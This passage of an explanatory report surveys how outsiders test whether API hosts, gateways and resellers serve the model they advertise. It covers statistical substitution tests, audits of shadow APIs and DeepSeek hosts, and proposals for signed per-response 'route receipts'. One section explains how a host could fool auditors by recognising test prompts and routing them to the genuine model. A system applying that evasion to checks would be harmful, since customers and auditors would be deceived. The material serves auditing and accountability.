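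Substitution is harder to detect when the host swaps the model on only some requests. In simulations, KBF had a 95% chance of detecting it only once the substituted share reached a threshold of 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models. AgentProv needed an even larger share. It failed to detect a mix in which GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test specifically for partial substitution. They start from the observation that honest hosts serve the same model in many ways, with different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repetition. These choices tend to make the *whole batch* of answers more or less surprising to the claimed model, whereas substitution adds *individual* answers that don't fit. For each answer, the test computes

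$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the token at position $t$ is to a local copy of the model, $H_t$ is how surprising a token there should be on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The test adjusts one temperature for the whole batch so that the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. It flags the host if the count is higher than it would normally be under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

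When a host substituted another model on 10% of 200 requests, the test's median power was 99% across 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, power on short answers was only 33%, and it fell to 9% when the host substituted 5% of requests. Perfect probes would almost certainly catch either host with 200 requests. On long answers, power never exceeded 7% against one version of that older model, served from its developer's own platform. When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the equality and rank-based tests to allow for the same legitimate configurations, neither test had any power against 10% substitution by the models they tested.

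The result depends heavily on which configurations count as "legitimate". When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list of these configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. With the penalties included, it still flagged a host that openly documents its system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list also includes 8-bit and, for some tests, 4-bit weights, so a host running at low precision can pass by design. This is reasonable for detecting a swapped model, but a customer who pays for 16-bit weights needs a different test.

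The tests also differ in what they require from the auditor:

| Test | What the auditor compares answers with | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Labelled answers from each candidate model | 8 requests |
| Model Equality Testing | A trusted copy, or the same service earlier | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
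| Log-probability tracking | The same service earlier | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| AgentProv | A trusted copy or the official API | 1,000 requests, under $1 |
| KBF | The official API | Up to $0.67 per audit, after set-up |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, and a few minutes on one chip |

Cai and colleagues now seem too pessimistic about detecting wholesale substitution, which outsiders can do for less than a dollar if they have a trusted reference. Their conclusion holds up much better when a provider uses 8-bit weights or sends only a small share of requests to a different model. For a closed model, the trusted reference is usually the developer's own API, so outsiders can use these tests to show that a reseller's responses differ from the developer's, but not that the developer is serving the model it evaluated.

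### What if the provider recognises the test?

All of these results depend on the host treating test requests like any others. A host that recognises test requests can send them to the genuine model and everyone else's requests to a cheaper one. The auditor then accurately measures a service that ordinary customers never receive. Better statistics don't help, because every answer in the sample comes from the genuine model.

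Providers can most easily recognize a test, and treat it differently from ordinary traffic, when its prompts are fixed or unusual. LLMmap's eight prompts are public, and a monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour stands out because few customers do that. Chauvin and colleagues argue that giving their monitor special treatment would create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for an anonymous reseller.

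Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary questions, replacing them often and keeping some private. Wang and colleagues showed why unfamiliar questions help by fine-tuning a small model to copy the tool choices of a larger model from the same family. The small model passed in situations it had been trained on but failed in new ones. KBF can generate new facts for each audit and rewrite them as everyday questions.

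These precautions make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and Fang and colleagues say that KBF offers no cryptographic security against a host that recognises every probe. A pass on the equality test describes the answers the auditor received and, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) says, doesn't certify that a service is faithful. If the host can tell the insurer's customers' questions from the auditor's, it could treat those customers differently.

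## What did audits of hosts, gateways and resellers find?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran their equality test on commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one service.) They found that some endpoints' answers followed a different distribution from those of the reference weights. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) count ten tests for each verdict, each with 200 to 250 requests to the host.

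The audit found some statistical support for a common suspicion about hosts, but it couldn't show why the answers differed. Newer audits have the same problem, and some cover sellers that are much harder to hold accountable than a commercial host of Llama.

### Resellers used in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* is an audit of shadow APIs led by researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre. Shadow APIs exist largely because American developers don't sell access in some countries, including China, and because official prices are high for students and small research groups.

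The researchers began with papers from two 2024 conferences whose authors had published their code. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, which led to more projects and resellers, and repeated this until they found nothing new. They found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals whose identity nobody could verify. Four of the 17 have since shut down.

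Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints. The researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, to find the known model that each endpoint most resembled. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right one, but their answers were much further from that model's stored fingerprint than the official API's were.

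The 11 mismatches are of very different kinds:

| Closest match | Requested model → matched model | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A small model from another developer | GPT-5 → GLM-4-9B (A and E); GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-7B (H); DeepSeek-Chat → Gemma-2-9B (H) | 4 |
| A larger or newer relative | GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o (A); GPT-5-mini → GPT-5 (H); Gemini-2.0-flash → Gemini-2.5-flash (A and E) | 4 |
| The same developer's non-thinking model | DeepSeek-Reasoner → DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) | 2 |
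| A specific earlier release | DeepSeek-Chat → DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A) | 1 |

A reseller trying to cheat its customers would be unlikely to answer requests for GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5. LLMmap may have confused the two closely related models, or the reseller may have forwarded requests to whatever model it had credit for. A lost "thinking" setting could explain the two DeepSeek-Reasoner cases. That would still be a serious fault, since service A's version scored about 39 percentage points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems.

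LLMmap matched the two GPT-5 endpoints in the first row to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% when the researchers tested it, so a much stronger model probably answered the maths questions. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the match may show little more than that the answers didn't look like GPT-5's.

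The evidence for substitution is stronger for GPT-4o-mini at service H. The endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B, and its maths score was far below the official model's. H charged 9% more than OpenAI. A customer who checked only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, could easily have missed the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%.

#### How reliable were the tests?

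The researchers built six endpoints to measure how often their methods go wrong. Three served the advertised model, and three served a substitute based on the mismatches above, such as GLM-4-9B labelled as GPT-5.

| Method | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Substitution missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Equality test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so random error can't explain 11 flags. But the six endpoints differed only in the model they served, and real resellers may also add prompts or change settings. In Fang and colleagues' tests, such changes often made LLMmap flag a genuine model. A shadow API that sent every request to the right model but added a system prompt could therefore fail far more than 3% of the time.

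The researchers also ran the equality test on the shadow APIs, using several sets of prompts. It flagged 40 of 66 combinations of endpoint and prompt set. The result for an endpoint often depended on the prompts. The test flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints when the prompts were maths problems and 16 when they were science questions.

### The right model with the wrong answers

Accuracy fell most at endpoints that had passed the fingerprint test. Google's own API scored 83.82% with Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, while all three shadow APIs scored about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, they scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's API. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, and the equality test flagged none of them on maths problems.

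The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the genuine model with its thinking switched off or sharply reduced to save money. This is possible, but the three services failed in a suspiciously similar way. Each agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Three operators who were cutting costs independently would be unlikely to land so close together. They may have bought access from the same supplier, or used the same gateway software with the same fault. (Eleven of the 17 services run on one open-source program or a derivative of it.)

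A medical researcher who used one of these services would have concluded that Gemini-2.5-flash was bad at medicine, and a safety researcher might have judged the model safer than it was. In one attack, which disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the shadow APIs scored about 0.67.

The researchers found no significant relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, and say this "directly refutes" the idea that expensive shadow APIs are more faithful. That claim is too strong, because a sample of 24 endpoints at three services could easily miss a moderate relationship.

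### Ten gateways

Gateways also sell access to closed models, and some are ordinary businesses with public price lists. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audits ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. It doesn't name the gateways, so customers can't avoid the worst ones and other researchers can't easily repeat the audit.

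GateScope has 55 test questions on maths, science, recent events and geography. Each one asks the model to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. Software then measures features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the answer is correct, and a classifier decides whether the response looks like the advertised model's. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the gateways received all 55 questions or a subset of 12, but the main percentages fit 55 questions asked five times each.)

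The classifier recognised 97% of the official API's answers as GPT-5's. Five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

The gateway that scored 13% for GPT-5 may have sent more than 13% of requests to the real model. If it ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the shorter reasoning and additional mistakes could make the classifier reject it. The classifier recognised no model at this gateway more than 63% of the time, which suggests that the gateway did something to all its traffic, such as adding a prompt or diverting a share of requests. Another gateway, labelled a\*yi, scored 87% for gpt-4.1-mini but only 42% for gpt-4.1, although the official API scored about 90% for both. A prompt added to every request probably wouldn't cause such a difference, so substitution is a more plausible explanation.

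Lin and colleagues also checked the gateways' bills. They multiplied the number of tokens each gateway reported by its published prices and compared the result with the actual charge. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount. One overcharged by 7.6% and another, labelled o\*ey, by 62.8%.

The gateway with the 62.8% gap did well on most identity checks. The classifier recognised 92% of its GPT-5 answers and 96% of its Gemini-2.5-pro answers, and the Gemini figure matched that for Google's own API. The gateway that scored 13% for GPT-5 billed for GPT-4o exactly at its listed price. Accurate billing is therefore weak evidence that a gateway served the right model, and vice versa.

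The billing check also doesn't detect whether gateways pass on OpenAI's cache discount. OpenAI charges less for text repeated from earlier in a conversation, which it keeps in a cache. Nearly half the input in the official test conversations qualified for this discount, but seven of the ten gateways recorded no cached tokens in their billing data. Their customers may have missed the discount. The check wouldn't count this as an overcharge because it compares each gateway's charges only with its own reported usage and prices.

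Finally, Lin and colleagues held 25-turn conversations to see whether gateways dropped earlier messages. They told the model that its favourite toy was LEGO, changed this to Transformers at turn 11, discussed electric vehicles for a while, and then asked about the toy. OpenAI's own GPT-5 passed the final check in four of five conversations, while a\*yi's version passed in one. Silently cutting old messages to save money would produce this result, but so would using a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini, however, did better through a gateway, passing in four of five conversations at o\*ey and two of five at OpenAI. Chance may account for some of these differences, because each result comes from only five conversations.

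### Different hosts, same open weights

Hosts of open-weight models have less reason to substitute something else, since the weights are free, but their services still vary widely. Li and colleagues define a hosted service by eight properties, and they measured several of these properties on their platform, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025.

Hosts typically charged within 5% of the official price for popular models. Speed varied much more, and the developer's own service wasn't always the fastest. When AI Ping chose among hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2 for about a million requests, average output speed was about 90% higher than with DeepSeek's official service. At some hosts that had handled over a million calls, less than 0.3% of responses were slow, compared with nearly 5% at some smaller hosts. Hosts also accepted different amounts of text for the same model.

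Li and colleagues found that some hosts misreported errors. Web services return a status code with each response, and 200 means success. Some hosts returned 200 with an empty response or an error message instead of an answer. If the insurer's software relied on the code, its customer might see a blank reply to her question about the burst pipe, and the insurer's log would record a success. Other hosts reported faults on their own servers as errors in the request, which could send an engineer looking for a bug in the wrong program.

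AI Ping runs a routing business, so it benefits from the finding that hosts differ and that routing is therefore worthwhile. Li and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and warn against generalising from their routing results. They don't publish some important numbers, including the threshold for a "slow" response. They also didn't test whether the hosts ran the same weights at the same precision, so some of the faster hosts may have gained speed by quantizing the model.

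OpenRouter has a similar interest. Clark's *Provider Variance* announced a set of OpenRouter endpoints that use only hosts with better records of calling tools correctly. Clark writes that the same weights at the same quantization should in theory give the same results, but in practice "differences emerge" because running a model at scale is complicated.

#### Moonshot's checks on Kimi hosts

A developer that publishes its weights has a reason to audit hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI released a test of whether hosts of its Kimi models handle tool calls properly. It sends a host a set of standard prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the main score measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one. The test also checks that each call is in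 the right format.

Those two checks can give different results for the same host. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks, or 13% fewer. All of the calls were in the correct format, so Fireworks passed the format check perfectly. Some variation is normal, but Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services differed by only about 1%.

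In April 2026, Moonshot AI published a broader set of tests, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Users had been reporting odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to incorrect sampling settings, so it fixed the temperature and a related setting in its own API's thinking mode. It then found a large gap between its API and a third party's on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were "widespread". The new tests cover settings, images, tool calls, programming and long answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that short tests miss.

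Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promises a public leaderboard but doesn't include scores for individual hosts. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, and the announcement links to its official API, which it says gives a "major performance boost" for tool calls. The tests are mostly public, so a host can rerun them and dispute a bad result. However, that takes a lot of computing power, as Moonshot's full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each.

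A host can score badly without having changed the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to match Kimi K2's official tool-calling results using the serving program vLLM. On an earlier version of the test, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 tool calls without a format error. The developer's first attempt gave "shockingly different results". An honest host could have made the same mistakes in a service it sold to customers.

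#### Six hosts of DeepSeek

In August 2026, the Chinese press reported on problems at third-party hosts of DeepSeek and Kimi models. The paper behind the coverage is the one by Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. It tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (Tencent also has a cloud business that competes with several of the hosts.)

Wu and colleagues gave the model 12 prompts that asked it to choose a digit at random, sometimes with specified odds. They repeated each prompt 50 times at every host and compared the frequencies with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own API. A score near zero means the two distributions match. The 600 requests per host cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices. The team also tested each service on the 89 programming tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

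| Service | Difference from DeepSeek's API | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 48 (53.9%) |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 46 (51.7%) |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 (37.1%) |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 53 (59.6%) |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 (42.7%) |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 (58.4%) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.570 | 45 (50.6%) |

All six outside hosts differed significantly from DeepSeek, which passed when tested against itself. DeepInfra, the only host that declared it was using 8-bit weights, differed the least, so the lack of such a declaration didn't mean closer agreement with DeepSeek.

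The differences had no clear relation to how well the hosts performed on tasks. Alibaba Cloud differed most from DeepSeek but passed nearly as many programming tasks, and two hosts passed more than DeepSeek did. Each of the 89 tasks was attempted only once per host, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance. Accuracy on science questions was also similar across hosts, ranging from 69.7% to 74.7%.

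Sampling settings could explain some of the differences. Hosts often use a setting called top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens. This can change how often a model picks each digit without any change to its weights. Wu and colleagues matched the temperature across hosts, but their saved data don't include top-p, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

DigitalOcean may have scored poorly on programming because it was slow that week, as 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations in the model's output may also do more harm in long tasks, and DigitalOcean had the largest such deviations in a separate test. Reruns also make the hosts' scores harder to compare. Wu and colleagues repeated 57 trials at Volcengine Ark and 14 at Baidu after errors on the hosts' side, so Ark's high score leaves out a reliability problem that its customers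 would have noticed.

### Can the audits show fraud, or how common it is?

*Real Money, Fake Models* uses the phrase "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint that is sold under one model's name but has another model's fingerprint. It also says, correctly, that such a mismatch doesn't establish the operator's intent. That makes "deceptive" a misleading word for the category, which includes an endpoint that apparently answered GPT-5-mini requests with GPT-5. A reseller may not know what its own supplier is running, so an investigator would need evidence from inside the business, such as its routing configuration or supplier bills, to show intent.

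A customer who wants a fault fixed needs to know its cause but doesn't need to prove intent. The audits generally can't identify the cause because auditors see only the final answers, token counts and charges. Comparing several models at one service narrows the possible causes, as it does for the gateways, but doesn't establish which one is responsible.

The failure rates also can't be combined into an estimate for the whole market, because the tests measure different things. The shadow API study flagged 11 of 24 endpoints with LLMmap, which is designed to identify the model and tolerates small changes. Wu and colleagues flagged six of six hosts with the digit test, which can detect a slightly different distribution from the right model. Those six hosts could still pass LLMmap. Despite their higher failure rate, the established cloud companies are almost certainly no worse than the anonymous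 resellers.

The audits also sampled sellers differently, and none used a random sample. The shadow APIs came from researchers' public code, and the three tested were popular services that resell models to people who often can't buy them directly. Their 24 endpoints aren't independent, because one operator's software or supplier can affect all eight of its models. Service A had five fingerprint mismatches, H had four and E had two. Li and colleagues studied hosts available through AI Ping, and Wu and colleagues chose six hosts of one model.

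An auditor can also test different hosts without knowing it. OpenRouter reduces a host's share of traffic after a burst of errors or a jump in waiting times, but keeps a conversation with the same host while that host has the earlier text in its cache. An auditor who doesn't specify a host could therefore send 25 separate questions to several hosts and a 25-turn conversation to only one. If the results differed, the gateway would seem to have a problem with long conversations, even though the difference was between hosts.

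The studies used different methods, but they all found that service sold under the same model name can differ materially, and that a good result on one test is weak evidence about the others. The Gemini endpoints passed a fingerprint test but failed on medical questions. o\*ey's models looked genuine, but it billed incorrectly. Alibaba Cloud's random digits were far from DeepSeek's, although its programming was about as good. A buyer is better off testing the task it cares about, through the exact route it will use. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a badge doesn't show whether customers are still getting the service that passed.

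## What should a record of one response contain?

A verification badge can't show the insurer what handled a particular request. Schmalbach proposes that providers issue a "route receipt", a short machine-readable record of the serving path behind one response. The name comes from shop receipts, which show what a customer bought and the price, but not how the shop sets its prices.

### What goes on the receipt?

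Schmalbach's format has ten required fields. Four of them identify the record: the version of the format, an ID for the receipt, an ID for the request, and the time. The other six describe what happened:

- whether the model's name was a fixed snapshot, a moving alias or a router
- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safety system intervened
- the class of region that processed the request, such as "global" or one the customer selected
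- whether the response is complete
- which facts the provider has withheld

Optional fields record the requested model, the model that answered, the service tier, the reasoning effort, the tools, the number of retrieved documents, whether software shortened the input to fit, and the companies that handled the request.

The format is most useful where it separates the service a customer requested from the service they received. Suppose the insurer pays for priority capacity, but a surge in traffic pushes its request down to standard. The receipt lists "priority" under requested, "default" under effective, and "capacity" as the reason. The insurer learns that it didn't get what it ordered, and the provider doesn't have to reveal how it rations its servers.

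The record should also state when something did not happen. By entering "none" under fallback, the provider claims that no fallback occurred. A missing entry could mean either that no fallback occurred or that nobody was recording fallbacks.

Schmalbach accepts that providers will withhold information such as router scoring rules, safety thresholds and the model's hidden reasoning, but requires them to mark each omission. A redaction entry names the field and gives one of seven reasons: privacy, security, safety, trade secrecy, a contract, "not collected" or "not applicable". It can also list who may see the full value, so one receipt can serve four audiences. The customer with the burst pipe might see only the label "fallback used". The insurer's engineers would also see which model answered and a broad reason for the switch. The insurer's administrators would see how often fallbacks happen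 across all requests, and an auditor would see nearly everything, including the justification for each redaction.

The draft format is too lenient, though. The fields for the requested model and the model that answered are both optional, so a valid receipt can leave out the model's name. Five of the six descriptive fields accept the value "unknown", and the list of redactions can be empty. A provider could attach a receipt to every response and comply fully without telling its customers anything. Requiring both model fields, and letting providers withhold a model's name only by marking it as redacted, would fix the worst of these problems.

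The fallback field also needs a more precise definition. One of Schmalbach's examples marks a drop from priority to standard capacity as a fallback, so anyone counting fallbacks would count slower service together with answers from a different model.

### A contract summary that lost an exception

Schmalbach illustrates the receipt with Northstar, a fictional company that summarises contracts for corporate lawyers. Northstar tests its product on an alias, contract-pro-latest, and deploys it with priority capacity, file search and fallback switched on. After two months without trouble, one of its summaries calls an indemnity unconditional, although the contract contains an exception (an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses).

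Without a receipt, Northstar's engineers would have to guess among many explanations. If the receipt is accurate, it settles about half of them:

| Possible explanation | Entry on the receipt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answered after a failure | No fallback | Ruled out |
| The request ran at a lower tier | Priority requested and received | Ruled out |
| Software cut the contract to fit | Input not truncated | Ruled out |
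| The model ran out of output budget | Effort completed, response complete | Ruled out |
| A safety system altered the summary | No intervention | Ruled out |
| The alias moved to a new version | contract-pro-2026-04-18 | Confirmed, effect unknown |
| File search missed the clause | Six passages, four of them from the contract | Open |
| The prompt was bad or the file corrupt | Nothing | Open |
| The fault already existed at validation | Nothing | Open |

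Northstar had validated the product on contract-pro-2026-03-02, so its customers were using a version it had never tested. The engineers can see this only because they know which snapshot they validated. Test runs therefore need receipts too, because a team that logged only the alias during testing would have nothing to compare with the precise version on the production receipt.

The version change doesn't prove that the new version caused the error. Schmalbach has the engineers check whether one of the retrieved passages contains the exception, then rerun the request on the old snapshot with the same passages. In the story, the newer model summarises exceptions more aggressively. With a real model, Northstar would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each drops the exception.

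Receipts are also useful in bulk. When a customer complains that summaries are slow and inconsistent, Northstar checks its receipts and finds that some requests drop to standard capacity at busy times and others fall back to a smaller model. Northstar then turns off fallback for regulated customers and keeps it, with a warning, for low-stakes work.

### Which parts do platforms already provide?

On 29 April 2026, Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs for parts of such a receipt.

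| Platform | What its documentation covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web-search traces, citations, data-residency settings | Version behind an alias; broad fallback record |
| Anthropic API | Service tier, web-search calls and results, citations | Resolved version; full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, model chosen by the prompt router | Search-tool trace; region of each request |
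| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and latest names, thinking budget, routing settings, global endpoint | Record of the route served |
| Microsoft Foundry | Lifecycle notices, router modes | Record of the route for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings, fallback model returned, data-retention limits | Search-tool trace; single combined record |
| vLLM | Configuration and logs that the operator can see | Portable record for each answer |
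| SGLang (another serving program) | Configuration and metrics that the operator can see | Portable record for each answer |

None of the surveyed platforms offered customers a full, portable record of each answer. Schmalbach argues that platforms could assemble one largely from fields they already expose. That's plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, which report the effective tier of each request. But the entries for Google and Microsoft are settings and published notices, which describe what could happen to a request rather than what happened. The survey also did no live testing, so a platform may return more than it documents.

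The Anthropic row soon went out of date. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) published *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, which describes how the company's API reports a change of model. The response contains a "fallback" block naming the model that stopped and the model that took over. A separate list in the usage record gives the model and token counts for every attempt. They advise customers to build their statistics from that list, because the requested model's name will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

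Anthropic has since improved the block. In June, a streamed response carried no marker if the classifier had stopped Fable 5 before any text appeared. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a response now begins with the block, which also gives the category of the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". In one documented example, the usage list shows 535 input and no output tokens for Fable 5, then 412 input and 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8.

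The block still has gaps. It always gives the exact version of the model that took over, but for the requested model it repeats whatever name the customer sent. If that name was an alias, the block doesn't show which snapshot declined. It also has no field for the classifier's version, so it wouldn't show a change like August's loosening of the biology classifier.

Anthropic's *Data residency* documents another field that the survey doesn't list, which shows where inference ran. UK AISI's Inspect evaluation software now records which model served each generation when a test uses Anthropic's fallback.

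By June, OpenRouter also offered much more than its row in the table shows. *Router Metadata* describes an option that lets customers request a record of the requested model, the candidate hosts, any failed attempts, and each stage that altered the request or response. In its example, one stage compressed a conversation from 42 messages to 30. An engineer whose chatbot had forgotten something could find the cause in such a record. The auditors who held 25-turn conversations through gateways could only guess at the cause.

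This record is off by default. OpenRouter calls it experimental and warns that its fields may change without notice, so an auditor who opens one in three years may struggle to interpret it. Its "region" field gives the location of OpenRouter's own server, which may not be where the model ran. Cached answers don't include the record, because OpenRouter doesn't want customers to rely on stale routing data, but a link to the original record would identify the model that wrote the answer.

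Some products already have a version of the administrator's view. Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistant includes the name, version and provider of the model used in an interaction.

### How does it differ from other records?

Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A model card can help the insurer decide whether to use a model, but it can't show which system answered a customer at 14:03 on Tuesday.

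OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing requests through software, overlaps with the receipt much more. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the requested model, the model named in the response, the provider, tool calls and retrieval. Schmalbach distinguishes the two by audience. A trace is for the operator and may contain far more than an outsider should see, whereas a receipt is a short, redacted extract that a customer can keep. Given the overlap, providers would do better to generate receipts from their traces, using the same field names, than to maintain a second system.

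SLSA, a framework for software security, records how developers built a piece of software and what protected the process from tampering. Such a record could cover the serving program or the conversion of weights to a lower precision, but not what happens after a customer sends a request. A receipt could refer to the record by including a hash of the finished files, though Schmalbach's format has no field for this.

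### Fields to add

Schmalbach's format could have recorded some of the incidents since August 2025. Its safety field can record Fable 5's hidden weakening of answers, because it allows "intervened" together with a visible action of "none". But the format has no field for the software build, the classifier version or the base model. Providers can add these as private extensions, though two providers could then use the same word for different things.

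Precision is probably the easiest field to add, because the software that runs a model must already have this information. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) gives the precision of each locally run model, as the serving software reported it, along with a hash that identifies the weights. The researchers had neither for GPT-5.2, which they reached through OpenAI's API, and could give only its dated name and the two days in April when they collected its answers. A stated precision would give the insurer a definite claim to test or to write into a contract.

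A hash of the weights would identify the exact model files. For an open-weight model, a buyer could compare it with the hash of the developer's published files, as Replicate's content hashes partly allow. Quantized files have a different hash even when the host converted them openly and well, so the host would have to publish that hash too. For a closed model, outsiders have no files to compare, but if the developer printed the same hash in its system card, a customer could connect her answer to safety tests of those particular weights, rather than to a vague claim about the model family.

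A hash of the system prompt could show that hidden instructions had changed without disclosing them. The provider should hash the template rather than the finished text, because a prompt that includes today's date would otherwise get a new hash every day. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends hashing the prompt template and the chat template in any record of an evaluation, since formatting changes can alter a model's behaviour. It warns that even a good record doesn't guarantee an exact replay, which may also require the random states, the cache history and details of how the server batched its requests.

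A signature would show who issued the receipt and whether anyone had altered it since. But Schmalbach's receipt contains no hash of the question or the answer, so even if it were signed, a dishonest reseller could attach it to a different response.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, designed a way to bind them together. The provider hashes the request and the response and signs the pair. For a streamed response, which arrives in chunks $c_1,\ldots,c_n$, it builds a chain. In simplified form, with $H$ as the hash function and $r$ as the hash of the request,

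$$h_0=H(r),\qquad h_i=H\big(h_{i-1},\,H(i,c_i)\big).$$

The provider signs the last value, $h_n$, and the customer's software recalculates it from the text that arrived. If someone removes, reorders or edits a chunk, every later value changes, so the recalculated $h_n$ no longer matches the signed one.

An intermediary that rewrites the request signs its own entry, linking the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. The insurer would learn that a software vendor had changed the request, but couldn't read the vendor's hidden prompt. Guan notes that the design doesn't prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt exists.

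### Who keeps the record?

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) points out that a gateway chooses the host and also writes the record used to explain and bill for that choice. If the insurer has only the gateway's record, it can't tell when an entry is missing, so it needs a way to match that record to the host's. *openrouter_api 0.7.0*, a third-party client library documented on docs.rs, suggests that OpenRouter's records can include the host's name and the host's own ID for the request, which would make the matching much easier.

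*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger way to check bills. Whenever one company passes a request to another, the sender signs a description of it, the receiver countersigns, and both keep a copy. If the gateway later omits a call, the host can give its copy directly to an auditor. When the evidence shows a fault but not exactly who caused it, the auditor names the range of companies that could have caused it. In a test, the system rejected all 1,600 attempts to use validly signed but misleading records. It can't expose a call that the gateway and the host both conceal, because neither gives the auditor a copy.

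How long to keep receipts depends on how late a dispute can start. Schmalbach's format has retention labels such as "ephemeral", "regulated" and "audit hold" but doesn't set a period for any of them. After a fallback, Anthropic keeps its routing decision for only about an hour, but a customer might challenge an answer about a burst pipe months later. Du and colleagues put the retention period in a policy that the user signs before the work starts, and treat an audit as incomplete if the evidence is no longer available. Without such an agreement, the insurer should save each receipt when it arrives.

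Keeping receipts longer also increases the risk to privacy. Even if a receipt leaves out the conversation, its safety category, time and list of retrieved files can reveal a lot about a customer. Hashes aren't always safe either. Wang and Tian note that someone who knows a request was one of two possibilities can hash both and see which matches.

To make a request harder to guess from its hash, Guan mixes a random number into the request before hashing it. But the number doesn't enter the hash of an answer that arrives all at once, so someone may still be able to guess a short answer from its hash. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that stores the full request and output, encrypted, beside a signed receipt. Someone with the key can check the contents later, but the service must then protect a lasting copy of every conversation.

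Producing and storing these records takes few computing resources. In Wang and Tian's tests, 95% of the signed records were at most 1,748 bytes. At a million requests a day, records of that size would fill about 640 gigabytes a year. Their whole system, including encryption, added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time under light load, while live requests typically took over three seconds. Its peak capacity was about a fifth lower than an ordinary gateway's. These tests ran on a single machine, without the secure hardware the design requires. Du and colleagues' more elaborate protocol took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request.

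Staff time is probably the larger expense. Schmalbach lists access control, retention rules, interface design and customer support among the burdens, and someone also has to decide which of the four audiences may see each field. A large provider could easily take on this work. A small host might reasonably start with the model, precision and fallback fields and add the others when customers ask.

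### Can a signed receipt be false?

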